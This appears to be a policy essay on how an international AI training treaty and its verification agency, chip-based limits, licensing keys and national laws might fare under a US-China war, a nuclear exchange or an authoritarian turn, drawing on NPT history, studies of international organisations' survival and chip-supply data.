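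The United States decided before the NPT existed that the treaty would not bind it in a war. The NPT forbids nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. But the United States kept bombs in West Germany and other allied countries, and NATO planned for allied pilots to drop some of them in a war. The allies asked whether the treaty would prohibit this.

Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear…*, reprints the American answer of 28 April 1967. In it, the United States said that keeping its nuclear bombs on allied territory involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the NPT would "no longer be controlling". Some later accounts say "general war", a much narrower exception, but the text has no such limit and doesn't specify who would make the decision.

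American diplomats showed this answer to the Soviet Union the same day, and the US government put it on the congressional record in July 1968, just after the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union thought NATO's arrangement broke at least the spirit of the treaty. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), the Soviet Union muted its criticism because it had many nuclear weapons on its allies' territory. The two governments had taken a similar view of the 1963 test ban. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a record of the Senate's debate, includes a Soviet statement that the ban would not stop it from using nuclear weapons if "imperialist aggressors" started a war.

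A government might accept a cap on AI training on the same understanding. If it said so openly, its rivals could at least plan for the cap to end.

### Withdrawal clauses

The NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day of notice to leave, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

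The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has a stricter clause. A state that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out remains bound until the war ends. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, gave notice in 2025 while they were still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so that July it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The clause kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but did not make it comply. In an AI treaty, such a clause might also encourage members to leave at the first sign of a crisis, while they still could.

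### Which international organisations survive

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed, and about half of those had lasted less than 20 years. But 101 of the 218 had merged with another body or handed their work to a successor, so cooperation often continued under a new name. Large organisations are more likely to survive, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major ones since 1815.

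War was especially dangerous for security organisations. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the First World War or in the decade after it. These included both security organisations, but only two of the 19 that dealt with technical matters such as postal services and weights and measures. Four of the 24 organisations open to all countries died, compared with 12 of the 23 with restricted membership.

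A later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found a similar pattern between 1939 and 1949. Four of 25 technical bodies ceased to exist, compared with 15 of 39 others. New organisations did worst, and 55% of those less than ten years old disappeared. An agency that policed AI training would resemble a security organisation, and it would also be young if war came soon. MIRI's revised treaty would put the agency under two governments at first.

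These figures use a looser standard of survival than an AI regime would need to meet. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted a body as a survivor of the First World War if it was functioning again by 1929. One survivor, a European railway conference, was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. An AI agency that stopped work for ten years would have failed, even if it still legally existed.

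The effect of a leading member's departure is less predictable. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that a founder's exit makes collapse more likely, but that the exit of an economically powerful state was associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members reformed the organisation or the state later returned. The United States and China would each be both a founder and an economic power, so these results give conflicting predictions about whether an AI agency would survive if either left.

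### Moving headquarters and changing tasks

The International Labour Organization (ILO) survived the Second World War by leaving Geneva. German troops had occupied most of the surrounding area by 1940, according to McGill Library's *Interruption*, and 40 staff from 18 countries moved to McGill University in Montreal. The ILO cut its staff drastically and could not hold its 1940 conference. ICAO records that the ILO kept small offices in Geneva, New Delhi and Caracas. It returned to Geneva in 1948.

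The ILO also took a side. In October 1941 it held a conference in New York with representatives of 25 states. Kott writes in *Organizing World Peace* that the conference was meant to mobilise people against Nazism and prepare a lasting peace. Germany, Italy and Japan had already left the organisation. An AI agency could move in the same way, but it would then have little chance of inspecting data centres on the other side.

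The International Bureau of Education stayed neutral and changed its work. When it could no longer hold its annual conference, it sent more than 600,000 books to prisoners of war and issued postage stamps to pay for them. The European Commission for the Danube, which kept part of the river open to shipping, had survived the First World War, probably helped by its own income from fees on ships. But in August 1940 Germany declared it dissolved and remarked that this deprived the Allies of a valuable source of economic information, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts.

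The founders of an AI agency could give it a second headquarters and income that does not depend on yearly contributions. They could also write into its charter a wartime task that every side would find useful, such as circulating warnings about a stolen model.

### Five designs in three scenarios

The table shows how five design options would fare in three scenarios. In the first, the United States and China fight over Taiwan for several months without using nuclear weapons. In the second, a nuclear exchange destroys capitals and power grids. In the third, the elected leader of a leading AI state stops obeying the courts and stays in office, while the country remains rich and orderly.

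| Design | Limited war | Nuclear exchange | Authoritarian turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Useful if both sides answer | Useful until leaders or connections are lost | Still work, but the ruler controls what officials say |
| Monitoring without inspectors | Continues unless the enemy disables satellites | Patchy, with few people to analyse the results | Continues from abroad |
| Limits built into chips | Hold until the owner finds a way around them | Depend on what a chip does when it loses contact | Hold, but the ruler may gain control of them |
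| Duties in several countries' laws | Hold in neutral countries | Hold where courts and regulators survive | Hold abroad and weaken at home |
| A pre-agreed way to reconvene | Useful after a ceasefire | Useful if someone can speak for each state | The ruler's delegates could block decisions |

Hotlines are the cheapest of the five, but they depend on a working connection and an official with the authority to answer. Governments could reduce the technical risk by setting up several routes and naming deputies outside the capital, but they cannot make an angry rival pick up. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that had deliberately launched an AI-enabled cyberattack might also use the hotline to claim it was an accident and gain a few hours.

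Monitoring without inspectors depends on satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to do this without anyone's cooperation, which makes it the design least affected by a hostile change of government. But other countries find the results hard to check, so a government could exaggerate a violation to justify an attack. The system would also depend heavily on American intelligence, so if the United States turned authoritarian, the other members would lose much of their ability to monitor China as well as the United States.

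### What a chip should do when it loses contact

Limits built into chips could enforce a rule after inspectors leave. One approach puts each AI chip in an enclosure with a secure processor that checks the chip's work. The enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Such limits depend on honest manufacturing and on keeping cryptographic keys secret. A state with enough time and skill might defeat them, and it would have a strong reason to try during a war.

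Suppose each chip needed a new licence every 60 days. If a nuclear exchange destroyed the licensing office, chips designed to stop without a licence would shut down within two months, even in a neutral country that was using them to plan food deliveries. Chips designed to keep running would remain useful, but a government could then avoid the licensing requirement by disconnecting its chips from the office. A compromise would let disconnected chips run models to answer questions in small groups, but prevent them from exchanging data quickly enough to train a large model together.

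Countries could share control of the licences so that no single government could switch off another's chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five countries each hold a key, and that each has an independent 70% chance of still functioning after a nuclear war and a 10% chance of coming under a ruler who would abuse the key.

| Keys needed to issue licences | Chance that enough holders still function after a war | Chance that abusive rulers hold enough keys |
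|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five keys may protect best against abuse, but it would also let a single ruler stop every chip by refusing to renew the licences. The chance of having at least one such ruler is 41%. Requiring three of the five keys balances the two risks better in this example. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a war could destroy several allied capitals and a powerful country could pressure its allies for their keys. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement.

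### National laws and a plan to reconvene

If several countries wrote the same duties into their own laws, the rules would not all depend on one treaty or one government. A company that broke the training limit at home could still lose access to markets, suppliers or cloud services abroad. This works only while the company needs those other countries and the courts there are independent. A ruler could also order companies to disobey foreign law. Since 2021, China has had rules that let it forbid companies to comply with foreign measures it considers unjustified. A ruler could also use the country's own licensing law to punish developers whose models produced criticism of the government.

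The treaty could include a plan to reconvene after the shock. It could name two neutral meeting places, require a meeting within 30 days of a ceasefire, and keep the old limits in place for six months while the parties revised them. The meeting would need a neutral host and delegates whom the other parties recognised. After a nuclear exchange, rival groups might each claim to represent the same country. Members could reduce this problem by lodging a line of succession for their delegates in advance, but a usurper could exploit that list by arresting the people on it.

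Restarting the regime would also depend on its voting rule. If restarting any part required the consent of both the United States and China, either could block it. A lower threshold could let the remaining members resume incident reporting and safety standards, but it could not make an absent power obey a training limit.

### When an authoritarian government inherits the monitoring

Verification requires a government to know a great deal about its own AI industry. Depending on the design, the government might have records of what each large data centre computes, transcripts of interviews with researchers and a list of people who have reported violations. A ruler who took over that government would inherit these records. The ruler could identify a company training a model for opposition groups, cut off its chips in the name of the treaty, and find out which employees had spoken to foreign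 inspectors.

Ordinary records have become dangerous in this way before. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for administrative purposes before 1940. The German occupiers then used the registers to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust.

The best protection is not to collect the information. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of advanced chips, which would leave universities and small companies outside the system. They also favour technology that checks compliance without revealing a company's models, data or code. MIRI's much lower threshold would bring in many of those universities and small companies, and its restrictions on research would require inspectors to monitor individuals.

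Deleting records quickly would also protect people, but inspectors may need old records to detect a violation that began years earlier. A government could instead keep sensitive records outside the country, with a foreign partner or the agency. It would have to trust whoever held them with its industrial secrets, and the arrangement would be useless if a new ruler ordered companies to report everything again.

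### Chip supply in a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would affect the supply of chips as well as the rules for using them. Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2022 and South Korea had the rest, according to a 2024 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The report projected that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032. TSMC earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025.

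Factories outside Taiwan only partly reduce dependence on it. TSMC's plant in Arizona produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the chips still needed advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and most packaging capacity was in Taiwan. Almost all the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The machines that print the chips come from ASML, and many of the specialised chemicals come from Japan.

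China could stop Taiwan's chip production without hitting a factory, by cutting off its energy imports. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its largest source of electricity. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war at around $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. China would be unlikely to gain a working chip industry by invading, because the factories need foreign parts and engineers. Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines there.

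Chips already in data centres would keep working. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, faults in the chips and their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions. At that rate, even if every interruption meant the permanent loss of a chip, about 8% would fail each year, and two-thirds would still be running after five years. The United States would start with a larger stock than China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had 15%.

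The chip shortage would help a regime by leaving few new chips to track. But a coalition that relied on withholding chips would lose its main penalty, and people would have more reason to hide or steal the remaining chips.

### Whether nuclear war would make regulation less urgent

According to one argument, nuclear war would make AI regulation less urgent because advanced AI would be harder to develop. Frontier developers depend on stable electricity, parts from several continents and thousands of specialists, and a large nuclear war could destroy all three. Nuclear explosions at high altitude can damage electrical equipment far beyond the blast. An American test above the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause a famine that killed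 more than 5 billion people. Survivors would need electricity more urgently for water pumps and hospitals than for training models.

Rebuilding the chip industry would be slow. TSMC took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory to large-scale production, in peacetime and with all its suppliers intact. Rebuilding could take much longer after a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories and many of their suppliers.

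A dangerous AI project may need only a small part of today's industry. If 100,000 H100s survived, out of the millions of comparable chips now in use, they could together complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in roughly five months, running at 40% of their top speed. That is about the size of the largest known runs of 2025. They would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours. If 8% of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, those left after ten years could still repeat the larger run in about 11 months.

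Those chips would need about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes use. A government still at war might provide that power. Britain built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, during the Second World War to break German codes. AI that could direct drones, find enemy submarines or ration scarce supplies would be just as attractive, and existing models would be useful immediately. The officials who might have insisted on safety tests could be dead or powerless.

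The effect of a nuclear war on AI development would depend on the war's size. After a few explosions that left national power grids and most data centres intact, military demand for AI would probably outweigh the damage, and AI would become more dangerous as the rules disappeared. Thousands of explosions would probably stop frontier development for years in the countries hit, because of famine and the loss of skilled workers. The largest surviving data centres might then be in countries that stayed out of the war, some of which had never needed strict AI laws because they had never led the field.

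Even a long interruption to AI development would bring safety only if people used the time to learn how to control advanced AI, and most of the researchers who could do that live in countries likely to be targets in a nuclear war. The published knowledge of how to build such systems would survive in many more places. Once chip production recovered, developers could use that knowledge to resume work under governments that had never agreed to any limits.
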